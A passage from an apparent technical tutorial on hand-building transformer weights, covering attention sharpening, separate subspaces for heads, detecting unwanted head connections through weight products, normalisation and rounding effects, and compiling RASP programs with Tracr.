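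Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of positions, including the winner, that score within $t$ of the highest score. The critical factor is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

Far below $\Lambda$, the two highest weights become nearly equal. Far above it, one position gets almost everything. These statements are limits for long inputs, but the formula also gives a useful estimate for single heads:

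- For head M with one-hot codes, all $n$ positions lie within 1 of the top, so $\Lambda = \ln n$.
- With $j$ and $j^2$, only the target and its two neighbours do, and $\Lambda = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ at any length.
- For head C at position 2, with the score error of 0.01 from above, $\Lambda = \ln 2/0.01 \approx 69$. *Tracr*'s default of 100 is already past this point.

If keys tie exactly for the highest score, $\Lambda$ is infinite, because no factor can separate them. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a random model of the keys. In that model, the critical factor depends on how densely keys lie near the query, and global features of the context do not determine it.

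No single exponent worked best across trained models either. Hayase and Karakida multiplied attention scores by a factor proportional to $(\log n)^{\xi}$, where $n$ is the context length, and varied $\xi$. On texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5, although its default scaling uses 1. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate learnable factor for each context length, the learned factors fitted an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5. Such a factor applies to every head, including constructed ones, so as the text grows it sharpens a lookup head but also magnifies any small score error in an averaging head, making its attention less even.

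## Giving each head its own dimensions

Two heads interfere if they write to the same dimensions, no matter how sharp their attention is. The standard remedy is to give every variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. In *Tracr*, each subspace belongs to a single variable throughout the network. A head's matrices are then nonzero only in the subspaces of the variables it reads and the one it writes.

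According to Yang and colleagues, proofs usually have each layer write only to dimensions that are still zero. The transformer then works like a program without loops, in which each line assigns a new variable and can use all the earlier ones. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) apply the same rule to training in *Learning Transformer Programs*. In their models, a head's query, key and value each read one variable, and the head appends its result to the stream. Appending is the same as adding if the new dimensions were empty and the head's output is zero elsewhere. Because no two heads write to the same dimensions, Friedman and colleagues can convert the trained network into a Python program that computes the same function.

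### Building heads separately

A designer can write a head as if it had the whole stream to itself and decide later which dimensions it should use. The routing lemma in the cookbook of Yang and colleagues guarantees this. Suppose a matrix $R$ reorders, duplicates or deletes dimensions before a layer reads them, and a matrix $L$ does the same to the layer's output. The designer can absorb both into the weights:

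$$W_Q' = W_Q R \qquad W_K' = W_K R \qquad W_V' = W_V R \qquad W_O' = L W_O$$

$$W_1' = W_1 R \qquad b_1' = b_1 \qquad W_2' = L W_2 \qquad b_2' = L b_2$$

The result is still an ordinary attention head or feed-forward layer, so moving variables around takes no extra depth.

Parallel composition is the side-by-side arrangement of two transformers mentioned earlier. The heads of the first transformer get zeros wherever they would touch the second one's block:

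$$W_Q' = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_K' = \begin{bmatrix} W_K & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_V' = \begin{bmatrix} W_V & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_O' = \begin{bmatrix} W_O \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For the second transformer's heads, the zeros go on the other side. The feed-forward layers become block-diagonal:

$$W_1' = \begin{bmatrix} W_1^{1} & 0 \\ 0 & W_1^{2} \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_2' = \begin{bmatrix} W_2^{1} & 0 \\ 0 & W_2^{2} \end{bmatrix}$$

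and the biases are stacked in the same order. For a head of the first transformer, the query-key product is now

$$W_Q'^{\top} W_K' = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q^{\top} W_K & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

so its scores stay the same whatever the second block contains. (In the cookbook, the proofs of both lemmas print one of the two feed-forward matrices where the other belongs.)

The cookbook's transformers have one head per layer, so its proof stacks the widened layers, and the combined model's depth is the sum of the two original models' depths. Yang, Chiang and Angluin instead put the heads in the same layer. Their combined model is only as deep as the deeper original, and each layer has the heads of both.

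### The running example in 14 dimensions

Strict parallel composition would give heads M and C separate copies of the input, which takes 24 dimensions. But neither head writes to the input, so they can share it. Only the results need separate dimensions, and 14 are enough:

| Dimensions | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Token: BOS, x, a, c | Embedding |
| 4–8 | Position: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Embedding |
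| 9 | Constant 1 | Embedding |
| 10–12 | Mirrored token: x, a, c | Head M |
| 13 | Fraction of x's | Head C |

Neither head reads the constant, but a later head would need it for a BOS bonus. The counting model in *Tracr* also has 14 dimensions. It uses 12 for the input, one to mark which tokens are x, and one for the fraction.

The queries and keys use the one-hot selectors $P_M$ and $S^C$ from earlier, placed in the position columns:

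$$W_Q^M = \beta \begin{bmatrix} 0_{5\times4} & P_M & 0_{5\times5} \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_Q^C = \beta \begin{bmatrix} 0_{5\times4} & (S^C)^{\top} & 0_{5\times5} \end{bmatrix}$$

$$W_K^M = W_K^C = \begin{bmatrix} 0_{5\times4} & I_5 & 0_{5\times5} \end{bmatrix}$$

With $\beta = 10\sqrt5$, the sharpening factor is 10 after the model divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Head M's value matrix reads the x, a and c dimensions, and its output matrix writes them to dimensions 10–12:

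$$W_V^M = \begin{bmatrix} 0_{3\times1} & I_3 & 0_{3\times10} \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_O^M = \begin{bmatrix} 0_{10\times3} \\ I_3 \\ 0_{1\times3} \end{bmatrix}$$

Head C carries a single number from dimension 1 to dimension 13:

$$W_V^C = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0_{1\times12} \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_O^C = \begin{bmatrix} 0_{13\times1} \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

At position 2, head M attends to position 3, reads $(0,0,1)$ for the c there and writes it to dimensions 10–12. Head C attends equally to positions 1 and 2, where the x dimension holds 1 and 0, and writes 1/2 to dimension 13. Adding both results to the embedding of the a at position 2 gives

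$$(\,0,0,1,0 \;\mid\; 0,0,1,0,0 \;\mid\; 1 \;\mid\; 0,0,1 \;\mid\; \tfrac12\,)$$

Across the whole input, the layer fills the last four dimensions as follows:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mirrored a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mirrored c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of x's | 2/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

These are the values for hard attention. Softmax with a factor of 10 gives the same numbers to within 0.0002.

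### A deliberate fault

Now suppose a slip in $W_O^C$ makes head C write to the mirrored-x dimension as well. Row 13 of the matrix still holds 1, but row 10 holds a number $g$, the gain, instead of 0. The mirrored-token block then contains head M's answer plus $g$ times the fraction of x's:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | x | c | a | x |
| x, a, c with gain 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1, 0 | 3/2, 0, 0 |
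| x, a, c with gain 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

With gain 1, every entry in the x dimension is wrong, but the largest entry still gives the right token at all four positions, so a test that checks only the output token would pass. With gain 2, x and c tie at position 2, and with any higher gain the model outputs x there.

The model with gain 1 passes only because this input ends in x. On "BOS x a c a", head M returns a at position 1 while the fraction there is 1, so x and a tie. A gain below 1 never changes which entry is largest, because the fraction is at most 1, but it can still cause errors in a later computation that uses the actual numbers. The rounding layer from the previous section doesn't help much, since it maps the stray 1/2 at position 2 to 1/2.

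The stream alone does not reveal which head wrote the stray value. Friedman and colleagues give shared subspaces as a reason why it is hard to trace information through trained transformers. The weights do reveal it. In the correct layout, $(W_O^M)^{\top} W_O^C$ is zero because the two heads write to perpendicular subspaces. In the faulty one it is

$$(W_O^M)^{\top} W_O^C = \begin{bmatrix} g \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

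which identifies both the dimension and the strength of the overlap without running the model on any input.

### Finding unwanted connections between layers

The same kind of product shows what a later head picks up. Suppose a head R in the second layer reads the mirrored token, so $W_V^R$ selects dimensions 10–12. Then

$$W_V^R W_O^M = I_3 \qquad W_V^R W_O^C = \begin{bmatrix} g \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

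Head R should read from head M and not from head C, so the product for C and R should be zero. The designer can compute these products for every pair of heads in different layers and compare the nonzero ones with the connections in the specification. For larger heads, the singular values summarise each product. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of independent directions that pass from one head to the other, and each value measures how strongly its direction passes.

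Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between layers. To compare pairs of heads in trained models, they divide the size of the combined product by the sizes of its two parts. For the value route, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^R W_{OV}^C \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^R \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^C \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If head R copies the three mirrored dimensions to three new ones, its intended connection to head M measures 0.58. The accidental connection to head C measures 0.41 with gain 1 and 0.52 with gain 2, so the size of a connection says little about whether it belongs there. In trained models the measure is rarely zero even for unrelated heads, and Elhage and colleagues subtract the amount expected for random matrices. In a model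 with hand-written weights, an unwanted connection should measure exactly zero.

Head R's attention scores need the same check. Head R reads the sum of the embedding, head M's output and head C's output on both the query and the key side. Each score is therefore the sum of nine terms, such as the one that pairs head M's output at the query position with the embedding at the key position. If head R is meant to match mirrored tokens against ordinary tokens, only that term should be nonzero.

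A nonzero term is harmless if it adds the same amount to every position's score, because softmax cancels it. Two heads with zero products between them can still interact indirectly, because a feed-forward layer can read one head's output and write to the dimensions that the other reads. The designer therefore has to include the feed-forward matrices in the search, treating $W_1$ as a reading matrix and $W_2$ as a writing matrix. The method also assumes that nothing rescales the stream between the two heads.

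### A head need not have a single job

Connections between heads can also be useful, as in the Transformer Circuits Thread exercise with two previous-token heads. Head 1 copies dimensions 0–3 to dimensions 8–11. Suppose head 2, in the next layer, copies dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 to dimensions 12–15. Writing $W^1$ and $W^2$ for the two value-output products, the stream after both layers is

$$x_i + (W^1 + W^2)\,x_{i-1} + W^2 W^1 x_{i-2}$$

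The last term requires both heads. $W^2W^1$ has a single 1, in row 15 and column 0, so it copies dimension 0 of the token two places back into dimension 15. Of the two heads' eight value dimensions, seven carry content from the previous token and one carries content from the token before that.

Dimension 8 must be empty before head 1 writes to it. Otherwise, head 2 would also copy the previous token's original content from there, and dimension 15 would hold the sum of two tokens' content.

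Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and it has its own value-output product. Leakage also compounds, so if each head puts 0.95 of its attention on the previous token, the content from two places back arrives with a weight of only about 0.90.

An ordinary head devotes one attention pattern and all of its value dimensions to its job, even if the job is small. A virtual head can carry a single number, such as whether an earlier verb was in the past tense, without taking up a whole head. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little to the predictions of a two-layer model, but they suspect that larger models use them more. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could form virtual heads. In a constructed model, each pair with a nonzero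 value product is a virtual head, even if the designer didn't intend one.

### The cost in width

Giving every variable its own dimensions makes the stream wider with each head. In the models of Friedman and colleagues, where every variable has $k$ possible values, the stream needs

$$(2 + L \times H) \times k$$

dimensions for $L$ layers of $H$ heads. The 2 stands for the token and position variables. Four layers of eight heads with 20 values per variable take 680 dimensions.

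The growth is far worse if each head keeps a copy of everything it could read instead of one chosen variable. Theorists do this in "disentangled" transformers, in which every head appends its weighted average of the entire stream. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that they are equivalent to ordinary transformers made only of attention layers, as long as the width may grow with depth. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) gives the width after layer $\ell$ as

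$$d_\ell = (1 + H_\ell)\, d_{\ell-1}$$

where $H_\ell$ is the number of heads in that layer. Starting from the running example's nine token and position dimensions, two heads per layer would need 27 dimensions after one layer and 531,441 after ten. Even with one head per layer, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), the width doubles every time. Such models make it easy to see which head supplied what in a proof, but they are a poor template for a model that someone intends to run.

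### Erasing and reusing dimensions

A variable only needs its dimensions until the last component that uses it has read it. After that, the model can erase it and store something else there. Suppose a program has ten steps, each step uses only the previous step's result, and each result takes 20 dimensions. Writing every result to new dimensions takes 200. The program needs only 40 if it uses two blocks of 20, with each step reading from one block and replacing the contents of the other.

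A feed-forward layer can erase a value $y$ exactly with two neurons per dimension, by subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. Yang and colleagues use these neurons to cancel the whole residual connection, so that a layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Attention runs before the feed-forward part of the same layer, so if head R reads the mirrored token in layer 2, the feed-forward part of layer 2 can then erase it, and the heads of layer 3 can reuse its dimensions.

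An attention head can free them one step sooner by attending only to its own position and writing the negative of the old value, while another head in the same layer writes the new value. Both heads read the stream before either writes, so the old value cancels and only the new one remains. In this case, the two heads should write to the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasing in trained models, including heads that attend mainly to the current token and appear to delete what they read there. However, the head erases the old value completely only if all its attention is on its own position. With a sharpening factor of 5 instead of 10, erasing the mirrored c at position 2 would leave 0.026 for c, −0.013 for x and −0.007 for a.

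Overwriting is easier if the old value is known in advance. Yang, Chiang and Angluin store a flag as $(0,1)$ and have an attention head add $(1,-1)$ whenever it finds a position to read, which turns the flag into $(1,0)$. The next feed-forward part uses the flag to choose between the value the head found and a default. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) applies a similar idea to the entire stream. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 between layers, and the feed-forward neurons have output weights of −2, 0 or 2, so adding 2 turns −1 into +1. Each neuron tests $k$ coordinates with weights of ±1 and a bias of $1-k$. It outputs 1 if all of them match and 0 otherwise, because each mismatch lowers the sum by 2. Adding 2 to a coordinate that has already changed to +1 would give 3, so one neuron can set a whole word of bits only if the word is still at its default value.

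Reuse matters most for programs that run for many steps. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) runs compiled C programs by applying an 8-layer transformer once per instruction. The whole state of the machine fits in 1,024 columns of 155 dimensions, however long the program runs, so each step has to overwrite what the previous one left. *Latest Exact Match Attention* keeps long-term memory in the text that the model generates, so its stream only has to hold the current step. This takes $9w+62$ coordinates for words of $w$ bits, or 350 for 32-bit words. Li and colleagues also lay out the stream as a record of one step, with an address slot and a value slot for each write to memory.

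*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compares the two policies directly. *Tracr* stores every result in a new subspace, while the paper's own system writes a variable's new value into the subspace that held the old one. Either way, the designer must know all the values a variable can take before allocating its dimensions. Writing each variable only once is the better choice for a small model. Dimension 13 of the running example means the same thing in every layer, and a mistake in erasing cannot damage a later variable. Reuse becomes worthwhile when the program loops or has many short-lived results. (Storing variables in directions that are not quite perpendicular also saves width, but brings back some interference.)

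### One head per layer

Many proofs use only single-head layers, because a layer with $H$ heads can be split into $H$ layers with one head each. In the running example, the first layer would contain head M and a feed-forward part that does nothing, and the second would contain head C and the original feed-forward part. Head C now reads the stream after head M has written to it, but its output is the same because $W_Q^C W_O^M$, $W_K^C W_O^M$ and $W_V^C W_O^M$ are all zero.

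The replacement fails if a head reads dimensions that another head in the original layer writes to. Suppose two dimensions hold $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, and both heads attend to their own position. One head adds $v$ to $u$, and the other adds $u$ to $v$. In a single layer, both dimensions become 3. In successive layers, the first head changes $u$ to 3, so the second adds 3 to 2 and gets 5. To prevent this, each head writes to its own empty dimensions, and a feed-forward layer after the last head adds the results to $u$ and $v$, as Yang and colleagues do in their cookbook.

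The single-head version needs this extra working space, and its layers have to run one after another. For a model that someone will run, it is usually more useful to do the opposite and put several heads in one layer. The designer can move a head into the previous layer if the head reads nothing written by that layer's attention or feed-forward part, and this may save a layer.

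## Normalisation and rounding

Heads M and C write to separate dimensions, and all the unwanted weight products between them are zero. In most real transformers they would still affect each other, because a normalisation step rescales the whole vector at a position before the next layer reads it.

### Layer norm and RMSNorm

The original version, layer norm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

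$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = w \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + b$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Training sets the scale $w$ and the shift $b$, and a small constant $\varepsilon$, about $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = w \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2+\varepsilon}}$$

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm.

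The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition (post-norm). The current standard is pre-norm, in which each layer reads a normalised copy and adds its result to the unnormalised stream. Normalisation then distorts only what each layer reads, and the stored values stay correct.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows that most of layer norm is a fixed linear map. A designer can fold the scale and the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that read the stream, and the shift into the biases. What remains is one number per position, which for RMSNorm is

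$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d+\varepsilon}}$$

The squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ sums over every block of dimensions, so a head that writes a large value lowers $\lambda$ for everything else at that position, even if no other component reads the value.

### The running example under RMSNorm

Set every entry of $w$ to 1 and ignore $\varepsilon$. Before attention, each of the 14-dimensional vectors contains three 1s, for the token, the position and the constant. The factor is $\sqrt{14/3} \approx 2.16$ everywhere, so the designer can cancel it by dividing the weights by 2.16. After attention, positions 1 to 4 each contain four 1s and a fraction $f$, so the squared length is $4+f^2$:

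| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the stream | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Factor $\lambda$ | 1.673 | 1.815 | 1.845 | 1.815 |
| Fraction as the next layer reads it | 1.673 | 0.907 | 0.615 | 0.907 |
| Mirrored token's 1 as the next layer reads it | 1.673 | 1.815 | 1.845 | 1.815 |

The fractions at positions 1 and 3 are in the ratio 3 to 1, but the next layer reads them as about 2.7 to 1. Head M writes a 1 at every position, but the next layer reads these as four numbers that depend on head C's result.

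Layer norm distorts values more than RMSNorm because it also subtracts the mean. An empty dimension at position 3 becomes −0.70 instead of 0, and the fraction 1/3 becomes 0.05. Layer norm also creates connections that the weight products from the previous section miss. Head R should read nothing from head C, but their product has −1/14 in every row once the mean subtraction is included. With RMSNorm the product stays zero. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* points out that $\lambda$ does not change the ranking of a component's incoming connections, because it multiplies everything the component reads at a position equally. But no weight product shows the coupling through $\lambda$ itself.

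### What the factor breaks

A uniform factor does not change which entry of a vector is largest, so a model that only needs the right output token may still work. A ReLU feed-forward layer without biases scales its output by the same factor. With biases, the layer compares a scaled input with an unscaled threshold. Suppose leakage has left 0.8 for the right token and 0.2 for a wrong one at position 3. The rounding layer should turn the 0.2 into 0, but the factor scales it to about 0.38, so the layer outputs 0.27. Taking the thresholds from the constant dimension instead of the biases fixes this, because the constant is scaled by the same factor, though the right token then comes out as $\lambda$ instead of 1.

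In attention, the query's normalisation factor only sharpens or flattens a whole row of scores. The keys' normalisation factors differ between positions, so they make tied scores unequal. If a second-layer head repeats head C's selector with a sharpening factor of 10, position 3 should give a third of its attention to each of positions 1, 2 and 3. Under RMSNorm it gives them 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62.

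Lookups with $j$ and $j^2$ are even more delicate. When the target is position 100, it scores 10,000 and its left neighbour 9,999, so the neighbour wins if its key's factor is just 0.02% larger. The designer can repair both heads by shifting the scores so that the intended positions score exactly 0, which no factor can change. For the averaging head this means subtracting 1 from every score. For the lookup it means using

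$$2pj - j^2 - p^2 = -(j-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the target, and this requires $p^2$ in the query. The attention then goes to the right positions, but the values it carries still have their own factors.

### Limiting the effect

The simplest remedy is to leave normalisation out, as *Tracr* does. Svete et al. and Brösamle and Eckstein also omit it from most or all of their constructions, but both papers cite a 2024 construction in which small changes stop the norm from affecting the result. *MXNorm* (2026) mentions models trained with a saturating function in place of the norm. Such a function would distort large values, but it would not couple the heads, because it acts on each dimension separately. None of these approaches helps in a pretrained model, because its other weights depend on the norm.

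Storing every value together with its negative makes the mean zero, so layer norm can only rescale the vector. Yang and colleagues describe this as the best a designer can do in general. It does nothing about the scale. In the running example, the factors would stay at 1.673 and 1.845, because the squared length and the number of dimensions would both double. For true-or-false variables, however, the pairs (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) also have the same length. If every variable in the stream has a constant length, $\lambda$ is the same at every position and the weights can absorb it. One-hot tokens and positions also have constant length, so head C's fraction is the only exception.

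If a variable's length must change, making the variable small reduces its effect on other readings. Sah proves that if new content has $\rho$ times the squared length of what was already there, everything else shrinks by a fraction of at most $\rho/2$. (The bound ignores $\varepsilon$ and any change in width.) At position 1, head C's fraction gives $\rho = 1/4$, and the other readings shrink by 10.6%. If head C wrote a tenth of the fraction and later layers read it with weights ten times as large, the ratio between positions 1 and 3 would be 2.997 instead of 2.7. This is by far the easiest fix for the running example, but it works only because everything else in the example has a constant length.

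An architecture could choose which dimensions to normalise, though standard transformers do not. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* assumes "projected pre-norm", in which each layer applies a matrix to the stream before the norm. If head R selected only the three mirrored-token dimensions, their length would always be 1 and head C could not affect the reading. RMSNorm turns any single positive number into 1, so a fraction would have to be selected together with a constant, and the norm would then preserve the ratio between them. A more general version normalises $k$ selections separately and joins the results, and $k+1$ layers of the simpler kind can simulate it.

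With $\varepsilon = 0$, a norm can amplify a tiny difference of $\pm\delta$ to $\pm 1$, which helps in comparing two nearly equal numbers. But the norm acts on all dimensions, so Yang and colleagues first have to clip every one of them to $\pm\delta$, which discards all other magnitudes in the stream. With a realistic $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, a difference of 0.001 would grow only to about 0.3 instead of 1.

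### Dividing by a reference value

If the stream contains a constant 1 next to a value $y$, the next layer receives $\lambda$ and $\lambda y$ after normalisation, and their quotient is $y$. The layer-norm hash relies on the same cancellation. The division is difficult because an ordinary feed-forward layer has to perform it.

Sah does this for the gated layers that many current language models use:

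$$\mathrm{ff}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big) \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(s) = \frac{s}{1+e^{-s}}$$

These layers have no biases, and a single one cannot compute a step (1 when $y$ exceeds a threshold, 0 otherwise) at every scale $\lambda$. Since $|\mathrm{SiLU}(s)| \leq |s|$, each neuron's output is at most the product of its two readings in magnitude. Both readings are proportional to $\lambda$, so this bound shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^2$, but the output must stay at 1 above the threshold. Larger weights help only over a limited range of $\lambda$. In pretrained models $\lambda$ varies more than 250-fold, so the bound varies more than 62,500-fold.

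A sum of many neurons can recover the quotient, however. Neuron $k$ reads the constant through its gate and $y$ through its other input, both with weight $-e^{k\Delta}$. Writing $t_k = e^{k\Delta}\lambda$, its output is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-t_k)\,(-t_k\,y) = y\,\frac{t_k^2}{e^{t_k}+1}$$

The argument then takes three steps.

1. The fraction on the right is a smooth bump. It is close to zero when $t_k$ is far below 1 or far above it.
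2. On a logarithmic scale the $t_k$ are evenly spaced, a distance $\Delta$ apart. Changing $\lambda$ moves them all by the same amount, $\ln\lambda$.
3. Evenly spaced samples of a smooth bump have almost the same sum wherever the grid starts. The sum times $\Delta$ is close to the area under the bump:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{t^2}{e^t+1}\,\frac{dt}{t} = \int_0^\infty \frac{t}{e^t+1}\,dt = 1-\frac14+\frac19-\frac1{16}+\cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{12}$$

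The series comes from expanding $1/(e^t+1)$ as $e^{-t}-e^{-2t}+e^{-3t}-\cdots$ and integrating term by term. Multiplying the sum by $12\Delta/\pi^2$ therefore gives $y$, whatever $\lambda$ was.

Sah's spacing of $\Delta = 0.55$ makes neighbouring weights differ by a factor of 1.73 and causes a relative error below 0.0007%. The grid must also be long enough to cover the bump for the smallest and largest $\lambda$. Even a coarse grid with $\Delta = 1$ works well on the running example, recovering 0.996 at position 1 and 0.331 at position 3.

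A step function takes two layers. The first computes $p = s\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$, where $s$ is a large multiple of $\lambda y - \lambda\tau$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. Above the threshold $p$ is large, and well below it $p$ is almost zero. The second layer divides $p$ by itself using the same sum. The result is 1 if $p$ is large enough for the grid to cover the bump, and practically 0 if even the largest weight leaves $t_k$ far below 1. If $y$ is too close to the threshold, the result can fall between 0 and 1, so the proof assumes a margin on both sides of the threshold.

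When a head copies a value from another position, the value arrives multiplied by that position's normalisation factor. Sah's heads copy the constant alongside it, and a feed-forward layer at the destination divides the value by the constant to cancel the factor. This works for lookups but gives slightly wrong averages. If a head at position 3 averages the fractions 1, 1/2 and 1/3 with equal weights, the quotient is 0.599 instead of 0.611, because positions with larger factors count for more.

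### Rounding errors

The proof above assumes real numbers, but computers round their results. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers but only 8 significant binary digits instead of 24. In bfloat16, 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same number, so a counting head that returns 1/(n + 1) for n selected positions cannot distinguish 189 selected positions from 190.

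Sah's circuits need exact carries in arithmetic. They compare a total with thresholds such as 9.5 and 19.5, so the error must stay below 0.5. For totals up to 81, the worst-case bounds are:

| Arithmetic | Error bound | Exact carries guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.15 | Yes |
| TF32, a faster mode on Nvidia chips | 0.31 | Yes, up to 133 |
| bfloat16, with sums in 32 bits | 1.43 | Only up to 28 |

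Almost all of the 0.15 comes from a small adjustment that Sah made to every second neuron for bfloat16. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 numbers are half a unit apart, so a total of 80 that comes out one step too low equals the threshold of 79.5 and may not produce a carry. The measured errors were 0.12 to 0.50, well below the worst case, but they still flipped about 1% of carries in one of the two models. Running only the added circuit in 32-bit arithmetic fixed the problem.

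The older 16-bit format, FP16, has more significant digits than bfloat16 but cannot represent magnitudes above 65,504. The large negative inputs that switch off Sah's gates overflow to minus infinity, and SiLU then returns an undefined result. Limiting the inputs to ±4,096 prevents this. Compressing the circuit's weights to 8 or 4 bits rounded the smallest gate weights to zero and produced errors of 37 and 81, as large as the totals.

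### When rounding helps

Rounding can also remove leakage. Yang and colleagues note that softmax becomes exactly average-hard attention if a designer sharpens a head until $e^{-\beta\gamma}$ rounds to zero, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\gamma$ the score gap. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens once $\beta\gamma$ exceeds about 104. For a gap of 1, *Tracr*'s default factor of 100 is slightly too small and leaves unwanted weights of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, although adding them to 1 still gives exactly 1.

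Sah uses the same effect to make inactive circuits add exactly zero. An inactive gate computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = \frac{-z}{1+e^{z}}$$

and for $z \geq 89$ the exponential overflows to infinity, so the quotient is exactly zero. Some software uses a different formula that needs $z \geq 104$, and Sah's gates use about 307. Compiler settings that allow approximate exponentials break the guarantee. The flag that switches the gate off must also be exactly zero while the circuit is active. If the design instead cancelled two numbers of around $2{,}048\lambda$ in bfloat16, different rounding could leave a residue of about $8\lambda$.

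### Designing for low precision

A designer can also choose values that survive rounding. Brösamle and Eckstein do this in their softmax transformers, whose residual stream contains only −1, 0 and 1. They store a position as a binary number spread over many dimensions rather than as one precise number. By their calculation, bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas the same kind of rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

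When a head in this construction averages over several positions, rounding the attention weights causes only a small error, because the tied positions always hold the same value. The next feed-forward layer removes this error. Four binary digits after the leading 1 are enough for the attention weights, and one digit after it is enough for the activations.

Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs a larger model, with width and depth that both grow with the logarithm of the context length. For example, earlier constructions find the current position on a simulated Turing machine's tape with one precise average. Brösamle and Eckstein cannot rely on such an average, so their model adds up the recorded movements one layer at a time.

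An experiment on Sudoku puzzles fits this trade-off. Six-layer models trained to write out long searches of up to 16,384 tokens failed on many of the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. However, these models learned their weights, and a designer who writes the weights by hand can still need the extra precision, as with Sah's carries.

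### SHA-256

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes an attempt to compile SHA-256 with *Tracr*. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint, processing the input in 512-bit blocks. The author wrote it in RASP, but above about 400 tokens the compiled models became so numerically unstable that 1s and 0s were indistinguishable. The post does not identify the cause. Leakage is unlikely, because at the default factor even 400 unselected positions get almost no attention. The steep feed-forward functions that turn reciprocals back into counts are a more plausible source, since they also magnify rounding errors.

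The author then built the layers by hand, without normalisation. Each variable has its own dimension, with its bits spread along the token positions, and every head is a lookup that copies from a fixed distance away. Positions lie on a circle, a thousandth of a turn apart, so the target position's score is only about 0.00002 higher than its neighbours'. The author multiplies the keys by $10^{10}$, which raises this gap to about 200,000 before the usual scaling, far more than is needed to make all the unwanted weights round to zero. Scores near $10^{10}$ are accurate only to within about a thousand in 32-bit arithmetic. Errors of that size would break the ties between scores that an averaging head needs, but they are harmless for lookups with such a large gap.

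The finished program compiles to 26,000 lines of Python. It produced the correct hash of "hello world", the only input for which the post shows a full result.

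## Having a compiler or a language model produce the weights

Heads M and C are small enough to write out matrix by matrix. For larger tasks, designers usually write a program and use a compiler to turn it into weights. Since 2026, some have used a language model for the whole job.

### From program to weights in six steps

The program that head C is based on, the main example of the *Tracr* compiler, looks like this in RASP:

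```
is_x       = tokens == "x"
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

1. The compiler traces the program into a graph. The graph starts at `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output, `frac_prevs`, with `is_x` in between.
2. It works out which values each variable can take, because a one-hot variable needs a dimension for every value. `is_x` can be 0 or 1. Over four tokens, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The compiler's list may include values that never occur, but it never misses one that does.
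3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes a feed-forward block that reads the token dimensions. `frac_prevs` becomes a head whose query-key product is the "≤" table for positions and whose value-output product copies `is_x` into the output dimension.
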